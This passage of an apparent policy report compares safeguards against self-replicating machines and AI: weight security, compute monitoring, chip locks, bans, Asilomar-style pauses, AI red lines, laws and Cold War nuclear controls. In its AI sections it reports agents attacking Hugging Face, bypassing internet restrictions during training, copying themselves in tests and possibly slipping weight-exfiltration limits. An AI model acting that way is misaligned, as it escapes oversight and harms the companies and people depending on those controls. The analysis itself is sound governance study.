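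The guidelines were voluntary. The Foresight Institute argued that developers should adopt their own controls before others imposed poorly informed ones, and cited the rules biologists had adopted for genetic engineering. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed Freitas and Merkle, became their first corporate supporter in June 2000. Dyson thought the guidelines might be a little too cautious, but said people could relax them as they gained experience.

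By the sixth version, developers were to score their own compliance from 0 to 5. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) argued that redundant controls could make replicators "arbitrarily safe", but conceded that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls. He suggested that people might also need an artificial immune system to find and disable hostile machines, but recognised that someone might turn it against itself, as happens in autoimmune disease. The system could also have the same numerical problem as the predators if each defender could disable only a limited number of machines a day.

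### Giving up the free-standing replicator

*Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (Phoenix and Drexler, 2004) describes a fixed factory in which tiny machine tools would each do a small part of the work. The tools could make the parts for more tools, and a whole factory could make another, but only with chemicals, power and instructions from outside.

Jacobstein describes a related design of Merkle's, an assembly line in which small machines join molecular blocks into larger ones and pass them to bigger machines. A machine removed from the line would be as inert as a light bulb taken out of its socket.

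Most safeguards make a machine less useful to its owner. But Drexler (2004) argued in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that non-replicating machines would be simpler and more efficient for manufacturing. If so, manufacturers would have a commercial incentive to choose the safer design.

Some people suspected that replicators were abandoned for political reasons, because a design without them was less likely to frighten the public. The blog post *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* responds to the view that people would still need replicators to defend themselves against hostile ones. It grants that the political case for abandoning them was compelling, but maintains that there were solid engineering reasons too. Both kinds of reason could be valid, but the engineering reasons apply to factories rather than to defence. If hostile replicators were spreading exponentially, a defender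 might have good reason to want machines that could multiply as fast.

Phoenix and Drexler's proposal removed the danger from the tools themselves, but people would still have to control how many factories were built and what they made. Fixed factories could multiply rapidly if their owners kept ordering more, and they could also make weapons or the parts of a free-standing replicator.

### Protecting an AI model's weights

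An AI agent that uses a model on a company's servers already resembles a machine in the broadcast architecture, because its copies stop working if the company cuts off access. This safeguard fails once anyone outside the company has the model's weights.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 ways attackers might steal weights and described five levels of security. They thought no AI company could yet reach the highest level, which would protect against most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

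Companies can encrypt the weights, limit which employees have access and require two people to approve any use of them. They can also limit how fast data leaves the servers. Anthropic introduced such a limit in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. At one megabyte a second, for example, a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days to transfer, which gives security staff time to notice. The 119-gigabyte model from the Palisade experiments would take only 33 hours, so these limits become less useful as capable models get smaller.

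An employee could get round the limit by copying the weights to a portable drive. An AI agent might also find a way round it from inside, since companies now use agents for research on the systems that hold their models. In July, OpenAI failed to keep its agents isolated, which shows that such barriers can fail, although those agents were not trying to take the weights. A leak would be permanent, because the company could not take back the copied weights.

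A company that charges for access to its model has a strong reason to keep the weights secret. But a company may publish them if it wants outside developers to build on the model, which removes weight protection as a safeguard for that model.

### Watching the computers

If someone does copy the weights, the program still needs hardware to run on. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that AI chips are a practical point of control because they are physical, countable objects and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. A company that rents out these chips can verify who its customers are. It can also watch for unexplained use by monitoring how hard the chips are working and how much traffic they send, often without reading customers' data.

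Monitoring lowers the reproduction number by shortening the time before people remove a copy. If each copy lasts ten days and makes one more on average, removing copies after two days lowers the number from 1 to 0.2, and the population dies out quickly. But if the program found five times as many targets, the number would return to 1. Monitoring by cloud companies also doesn't cover private computers or the television boxes that Zhou and Freeman studied. These companies have a commercial reason to keep monitoring light, since strict checks cost money and may drive customers to a competitor.

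### Limits in the chips

Engineers have proposed building controls into the chips themselves. A trusted server could check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had developed location-checking software that customers could choose to install. Under a stricter proposal, a chip would slow down or stop working unless its owner regularly obtained a new licence.

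Nvidia's own experience shows how such limits can fail. In 2021 it released a graphics card that detected when its owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and halved the mining speed, to leave more cards for people who wanted to play games. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published software that removed the limit on some cards. By May 2022 a mining company had released a program that restored full speed. Miners had plenty of time and a financial motive, and they owned the cards. A limit built more deeply into the hardware would be harder to remove, but the owners of AI chips would have even more to gain from removing it.

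Nvidia opposes building kill switches into chips because hackers or hostile states might learn to use them. An enemy might similarly learn the signal that cuts power to a lunar factory, but a shutdown would do much more harm on Earth, where the chips might be running hospitals and banks.

Location checks and licences would also do little to stop a program that breaks into other people's computers, because the chip would be where it should be and its owner would have paid for the licence. The chip would have to check which program it was running, as game consoles do to block software the manufacturer has not approved. Such a rule for AI chips would give somebody the power to decide which models everyone else may run.

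### What lowers the reproduction number

The table compares how well the safeguards would withstand accidents, deliberate removal, evolution among copies and the commercial interests of the machines' owners. The last column gives each safeguard's effect on the reproduction number while it works.

| Safeguard | Accident | Deliberate removal | Evolution | Commercial temptation | Reproduction number |
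|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's laws or trained principles | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial | No direct effect |
| Generation counter | Strong for a few generations | Weak | Weak | Weak | 0 after the last generation |
| Remote power cut | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial | 0 once the signal arrives |
| Sensitivity to crowding | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial | Can stay above 1 at the edge |
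| "Mule" factory | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak | 0 |
| Predators | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial | Below 1 with enough predators per replicator |
| Broadcast architecture | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial | 0 without the signal |
| Part or fuel that only people supply | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial | Below 1 when supplies run short |
| Fixed factory | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | 0 for a tool on its own; owners decide for whole factories |
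| Weight protection | Strong | Partial | Strong | Depends on the company | 0 for the protected model |
| Monitoring of computing power | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | Below 1 if removal is fast enough |
| Location checks and licences on chips | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak | Little effect on hijacked chips |

A safeguard can bring the average number of copies each machine makes below 1 even if it fails on some machines. If machines last ten years and their population would double every year without losses, each machine makes 6.9 copies on average. A lock that makes nine out of ten machines infertile reduces the average to 0.69, and the population dies out. This assumes the lock fails at random, so a fertile machine's offspring are as likely as any others to have a working lock.

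If the offspring inherit the broken lock instead, their line still has a reproduction number of 6.9, no matter how many other machines are infertile. This is the main weakness of generation counters and crowding rules, which machines copy along with their other instructions. A broadcast constructor has no instructions to copy, and a machine that needs a supplied part still needs it after most changes to its program.

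Designers can combine safeguards to make accidents much less likely. If two locks each fail once in a million copies, and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in a trillion. But this calculation does not apply when someone removes the locks on purpose. A person who learns how to remove one can then work on the other, and can then give instructions for removing both to anyone who owns the same machine.

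## Renunciation, agreed limits and law

Relinquishment is a deliberate decision not to develop a technology, or to give it up. If a machine is never built, nobody can remove its safeguards. Butler's Erewhonians practised an extreme form of relinquishment. Its best-known modern advocate is Bill Joy, whose *Wired* essay of April 2000 started an argument about how much people would have to give up and whether anyone could make them.

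### Joy's case

Joy compared the weapons of the twentieth century with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programmes tended to need large facilities, so mostly governments built them. Joy thought the new technologies would require little except knowledge. Their products could also copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single replicator can become a vast population, so a small group could do damage on a scale that once took a state.

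He worried about how many people would have the knowledge because the risk of a release grows with their number. Suppose each person able to release a dangerous replicator has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so is then about 0.1 per cent a year if a thousand people have the ability, and about 63 per cent if a million do.

Joy rejected moving into space as a remedy because most people would stay behind and the danger might follow the rest. He also rejected building defences against replicators, which he thought would be at least as dangerous as the replicators. He proposed instead to limit the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Scientists would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, and verification would have to cover companies as well as government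 laboratories.

Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969. In his account, the weapons would have taken enormous effort to create but others could then have copied them easily, so the country was safer without them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that the convention has 188 member states and that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in its 50 years.

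That record covers only the use of weapons, not their development, which is what relinquishment is about. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly built up a huge biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Joy wanted a verification regime "similar to that for biological weapons", but the convention has no provisions for verification.

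### Broad and narrow bans

Joy had become alarmed after meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Kurzweil replied to the essay that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that self-replicating technologies were feasible and dangerous, but disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, or how much to give up. People could renounce all modern technology, as Kaczynski wanted, or whole fields such as nanotechnology, or only particular kinds of machine. He thought that only the narrowest kind of ban could work.

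Kurzweil argued that nobody could simply cancel nanotechnology, because it results from many projects that make things smaller for different reasons. The research that could produce a new pathogen also produces medicines. If responsible researchers abandoned such a field, others would continue in secret and be the only ones with the expertise. A narrow ban avoids most of these problems. Kurzweil's examples were the Foresight Institute's rule against machines that can replicate in a natural environment, and a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions.

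The philosopher Max More was harsher, calling relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He thought enforcing it would create a "frightening dystopia".

Joy never specified which knowledge scientists should forgo, so Kurzweil may have overstated what Joy was asking for. The omission is also a serious weakness in the proposal, because nobody can obey or enforce a ban without knowing what it covers.

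The argument that a ban would drive work underground is strongest when the work is easy to hide. A small laboratory can grow bacteria in secret, but a data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts is hard to conceal. A ban can also reduce the danger without stopping everyone. If it cut the number of capable people in the earlier example from a million to a thousand, the annual chance of a disaster would fall from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent, even if each person who remained were a hundred times as likely to cause one.

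### Whether society would adapt

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, argued in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) that Joy had overlooked society's influence on technology. They pointed out that people in the 1950s had expected a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties had slowed the industry "to a crawl". Genetically modified crops had seemed just as unstoppable until consumers boycotted them.

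Brown and Duguid (2001) gave more evidence in a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out*. In 1974, experts were still predicting 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there turned out to be about 100. The company that licensed StarLink, a genetically modified corn, earned less than $1 million from it and then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn contaminated other crops.

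Brown and Duguid also argued that replication depends on surroundings that people can change. Hand washing and sanitary codes limit the spread of germs, and a computer's owner can disconnect it from the network to stop a virus. Early self-replicating machines would be fragile and need specialised environments, which would give people a way to control them. Safeguards that make a machine depend on a supplied part rest on the same argument. Both are weaker when a machine can replicate in an ordinary environment, as an AI program could, because it needs only computers and those are everywhere.

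Their examples show that society can slow a technology, but not that it slows the right ones. While protesters were stopping nuclear power stations, governments increased the world's stock of nuclear warheads to about 70,000. People could object to a reactor near their homes more effectively than to a secret weapons programme. Society had decades to respond to nuclear power, but might have far less time with something that copies itself in hours.

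Brown and Duguid's view of AI has dated badly. They thought artificial life would remain "primarily a metaphor for" society, rather than a threat to it, at least until machines could do things like form a choir or survive a committee meeting. OpenAI's agents have since set up their own message board and organised an attack on another company.

But Brown and Duguid did not think society would adapt by itself. They described warnings like Joy's as part of the process, because people who hear them may act to prevent the predicted harm. If so, their argument is not a good reason to ignore Joy.

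### Deferring autonomous AI

The historian Michael Bess of Vanderbilt University had a more specific target than Joy. In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, he imagined a robot that redesigns itself repeatedly, faster each time, until it far surpasses its designers.

Bess argued that a truly autonomous and intelligent machine would find a way round off-switches, built-in morality and Asimov's laws, while a machine that couldn't would be only a sophisticated automaton, and much less useful. He concluded that people should not create truly autonomous machines until they are "completely certain" that the machines would not be harmful.

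The dilemma assumes that a machine able to escape control would also want to. An autonomous person can keep a promise that would be easy to break, and the machine in the off-switch game defers to its user because doing so serves its own aim. Bess later took this possibility seriously in *Controlling Things Versus Controlling Agents* (2022), which discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for "humble AI" that would defer to people for the same reason.

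Bess's condition for ending the delay is also impossible to meet. It requires complete certainty about such machines before they are built, but Bess himself wrote that people could not know what the machines were like until they had created them. The delay would therefore be a permanent ban in practice. A temporary delay would need a weaker standard, such as passing particular tests.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

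Biologists have already paused work on one self-replicating technology. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, which copied the new DNA whenever they divided. Paul Berg of Stanford University was working with DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals. His colleague Robert Pollack worried that it might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and human intestines. Berg put off further experiments because he couldn't be sure his staff were safe.

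*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a January 1973 meeting on laboratory hazards where Francis Black of Yale objected that precautions would use up grant money and delay the control of cancer. He thought researchers should accept some risk, even if five or ten people died.

That summer other researchers gave *E. coli* a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according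 to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In February 1975, 155 people, including 21 representatives of the news media, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide the future of recombinant DNA research. They debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume if scientists contained it properly.

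Some biochemists wanted to go further. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) quotes Erwin Chargaff's warning about the "awesome irreversibility" of the work. Liebe Cavalieri suggested that the Nobel Committee announce it would never give a prize for it, but Berg won one in 1980.

In July 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that matched the precautions to the risk of each experiment. The most dangerous work required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required a strain of *E. coli* so weak that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Physical barriers were still needed with the weak strain, because a litre of dense culture contains about a trillion bacteria and a spill could leave some 10,000 survivors.

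The pause was easy to accept because it was narrow and short. It covered only two types of experiment, and the letter asked for a conference early the next year, so nobody was giving up the work permanently. The NIH also funded most of the research and could withdraw its money. And scientists had a selfish reason to cooperate. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later explanation that they feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions".

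Commercial pressure was weak in 1974 but grew once researchers and companies were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the resulting bacteria and started again. Even so, private companies voluntarily complied with the NIH guidelines, according to Imperiale and Casadevall. Congress never made the guidelines law, though Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own ordinance in 1977.

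The early fears turned out to be greatly exaggerated, and the NIH relaxed many of its rules. The episode is good evidence that scientists can stop briefly while they assess an uncertain danger. But they never had to permanently give up something valuable that proved dangerous, so it is weak evidence that they would.

### Mirror-image bacteria

The scientists who have called for people not to create mirror-image bacteria are asking for a more permanent restraint. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. They do not exist, but *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid et al., 2024), published in *Science* in December, warned that they could be extraordinarily dangerous.

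Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria could evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect them either. Mirror bacteria would have trouble digesting most food because its molecules have the wrong handedness for them, but some nutrients are identical to their mirror images. A strain that could live on those nutrients might spread with few natural enemies.

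The warning about mirror bacteria had 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates. According to an account some of them published in Think Global Health, several had spent years working towards the technology, which might be feasible in 10 to 30 years. One of the 38, Kate Adamala, builds artificial cells, as does her colleague John Glass. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, they explained why they thought mirror bacteria were not worth the risk.

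These scientists could call for restraint early because the work was difficult and only a few laboratories had the skills. JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024) put the ability to make such bacteria at least a decade away, so no company depended on it. Giving it up would also sacrifice little, because chemists can make individual mirror-image molecules, which might be useful as long-lasting drugs, without making a living mirror cell.

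The restraint has not yet been seriously tested, because promising not to build something is easy while nobody can build it. As the methods improve, more people will be able to try, and eventually a single laboratory that ignored the warning might cause a disaster. But if funders and governments adopt rules before then, they will not have to overcome opposition from an industry that profits from the work.

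Researchers working on recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria could say exactly what they wanted to avoid and still do most of their other work. This is much harder with AI programs that copy themselves, because the skills they need are also useful for ordinary work. To copy itself, an agent has to find files, move them to another computer and install software, and people who run computer systems want agents that can do all of this.

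### Red lines for AI replication

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on catastrophic risks, held a conference on AI at Asilomar, choosing the venue to recall the 1975 meeting there. The conference produced 23 principles. Under the twenty-second, AI systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". The principle permits people to build such systems and does not specify the measures.

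Chinese and Western scientists went further in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. Their statement, signed by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among others, proposed several red lines, or limits that developers must not cross. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

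If "able" refers to what a system could do, developers have already crossed this line, because eleven of the models Pan and colleagues tested copied themselves without human help. If the line only forbids systems from copying themselves without approval, most of those tests did not cross it, because the researchers had ordered the copying. The narrower reading is easier to accept but gives people less warning, since a violation would mean a system had already copied itself without permission.

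The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with strong means of enforcement. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the United Nations that September, and more than 200 prominent people signed it. The call left governments to choose the red lines, but its organisers' examples included bans on unauthorised self-replication and on systems that people could not shut down immediately.

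A useful red line would need a test that gives the same result in different laboratories. "Able to copy itself" could mean success in one trial out of ten on an undefended computer, or in nine out of ten on a well-defended one. The first threshold would cover many models that pose little danger, while the second might identify dangerous models too late.

### The developers' thresholds

AI companies set their own limits in safety policies, which usually specify a capability and the precautions the company will take once a model has it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that would trigger stricter security. In October 2024 the company replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities in general. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would run further tests and prepare safeguards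 faster, but would not automatically apply stricter ones.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had previously included self-replication in a risk category called model autonomy. Its new framework set formal thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but listed self-replication among the topics that needed more research.

There is a reasonable case for these changes. A model that can copy itself but do little else is not very dangerous, and the companies already test for the hacking and research abilities that would make a replicating system much more dangerous. But the changes also removed an early warning. The success rate of Anthropic's models in the Palisade experiments rose steeply within a year, and with a replication threshold, the company would have had to decide what that rise meant.

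A company can also weaken its promises whenever they become inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

### Laws and the White House accord

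Laws are harder to drop, but the main ones require developers to assess and report dangers rather than forbidding particular capabilities. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations carries this risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The act's introductory text lists models that copy themselves as one possible risk.

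Companies may sign an accompanying code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control. They must also report any serious security breach within five days, including one in which a model copies out its own weights.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. These include a model evading the control of its developer or user, if this could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to a billion dollars of damage. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

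| Measure | Loss of control | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce the risk | Five days if a model copies out its weights | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Publish and follow a plan for assessing the risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
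| New York, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar plan | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | None in law | None in law |

California counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it would not count under that rule. It might count under a separate rule on models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a law requires reports only after injuries, many accidents that people could learn from will go unreported.

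The penalties are also small for the largest companies, except in Europe. A $1 million fine is less than ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year. A company that publishes a false safety plan or breaks its own plan could still lose much more through lawsuits or lost trust.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It may mainly give outsiders more information, if the auditors are independent and can publish what they find.

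### Pauses and calls to slow down

AI companies had paused some of their own work in the summer before the accord. In August OpenAI announced that, after the Hugging Face attack, it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the company then paused training of its most capable models, along with tests and other uses in which they could operate software tools. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

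Like the pause on recombinant DNA research, these pauses stopped particular work until researchers had better precautions. But the biologists agreed publicly on the conditions for resuming, while OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its own additional safeguards. Other companies were also free to continue.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader approach in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the speed of development, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, posted that "Dario is right".

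Coordination matters because a company that pauses alone for a long time can fall behind its rivals. A developer two months ahead of its nearest rival can pause for two weeks and keep most of its lead, but if it pauses for six months, it ends up four months behind. If both pause, neither loses its position, but each could gain by secretly continuing. American antitrust law could also be an obstacle, since it generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce.

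Evaluators inside the companies could make cheating harder, because they would see training runs that outsiders cannot. They would not have to stop anything themselves, since companies would be more willing to slow down if they could trust reports that their rivals had done so too.

Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry did not need a slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A general slowdown would also delay useful and harmless work, so his argument is reasonable if companies respond well to the problems they find. But this depends on each company recognising the danger in time, and OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

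Trump opposed a slowdown more firmly. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day he signed the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Without government support, the companies would have to enforce any agreement on pace themselves, and developers who had not joined could ignore it.

Amodei's proposal had not visibly slowed his own company by 5 November, when METR reported the acceleration in Anthropic's models. Most of the period METR studied came before his essay, so the finding is weak evidence about whether his proposal could work. The acceleration gives evaluators and regulators less time to act between one generation of models and the next.

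## How nuclear risk was managed in the Cold War

Governments have been trying to prevent a nuclear catastrophe since 1945, much longer than AI companies have been making agreements about dangerous technology. In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one atomic bomb each. During the Cold War that followed, which lasted until 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons but used none in war. They relied on the threat of retaliation and on locks, rules, treaties and inspections, many of which they adopted after something had gone wrong.

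### The plan to own the world's uranium

The earliest plan would have taken nuclear technology out of every country's control. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, March 1946) advised the US State Department on how to do this. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two officials who led the work.

The consultants rejected the idea of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to look for violations. Making reactor fuel involves most of the same steps as making a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess a country's intentions. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, and few good scientists would want such dreary work. Inspectors also couldn't recognise a factory that worked on an unfamiliar principle. Any country that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

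The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium, the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and run every dangerous nuclear plant. This would make inspection much easier, because any uranium mine outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also do its own research, so it would know as much as anyone trying to deceive it.

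The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his main change was to add "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and discussing controls afterwards. A UN commission adopted Baruch's plan 10-0 that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

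The veto was the most visible disagreement, but it was harder to settle whether the controls or American disarmament should come first. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while only the United States had the bomb. The Americans were worried about the Soviet army in Europe, so they would not give up their bombs until the controls worked.

The Soviet position moved a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Joseph Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. But Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, so better terms would probably not have saved the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

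### Coded locks and two-person rules

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons across Western Europe, some on allied aircraft. American officials worried about an ally seizing a weapon or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. President Kennedy sent no more weapons until there were plans to lock them.

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a numerical code, which a higher headquarters can hold. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered these locks for all the weapons assigned to NATO. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, estimated the cost at about $23 million.

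Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest: stop a lone madman, meet the legal requirement of American control, prevent troops from firing without orders in a crisis, and make a stolen weapon useless. He thought no lock could fully achieve the last until weapons could destroy themselves if tampered with.

A locked weapon is useless if its code never arrives. Wiesner answered that commanders could give the codes to officers in the field if necessary, but this would remove the protection in a crisis, when it mattered most. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the Air Force kept the launch locks on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 so that they would not delay a launch. The Air Force denied this.

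Two-person rules protect against a single person who is disloyal, unstable or careless. No one may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each person must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers had to turn keys at the same time in switches too far apart for one person to reach both, and a second crew elsewhere normally had to do the same. These rules don't help if everyone believes the same false information. They also don't apply to the American president. A 1948 draft of the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president, who still doesn't need anyone else's consent.

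Neither measure would necessarily stop a bomb from exploding in a plane crash. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from detonating. Afterwards, designers did more to isolate the firing circuits from stray electricity.

### The hotline and the rules for ships

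In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. During the crisis that followed, American staff needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode an important message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. The hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones. Written messages gave leaders time to think and made mistranslation less likely.

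Leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the American planes heading towards the area were only going to help the ship. A hotline is useful when each side wants the other to know what it is doing. It can't prevent a war that one side wants, and leaders can lie over it.

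American and Soviet warships followed and harassed one another at sea. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required ships to keep clear of each other's formations, signal what they were doing, and refrain from mock attacks such as aiming guns at the other side's ships. Naval officers met regularly to go through complaints, usually without publicity. The agreement was easy to accept because it did not require either side to give up weapons. It did not cover submerged submarines.

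### Stopping the spread

Four countries had tested nuclear weapons by March 1963, when Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. The Canberra Commission, a panel of experts that the Australian government set up in 1995, recalled that people in the 1960s faced the prospect of "dozens" of nuclear powers. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

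The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 deserves some of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. It recognises five nuclear powers, those that had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nobody knows how many countries would have built weapons without the treaty. Bombs are expensive, and countries such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, so the forecasts of the 1960s may have been too high.

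Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the promise much as an auditor checks a bank. Each country reports how much plutonium and enriched uranium it has. Inspectors then count and weigh the material, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. For each plant, they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480, it should have 120 left. If inspectors find only 117, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb.

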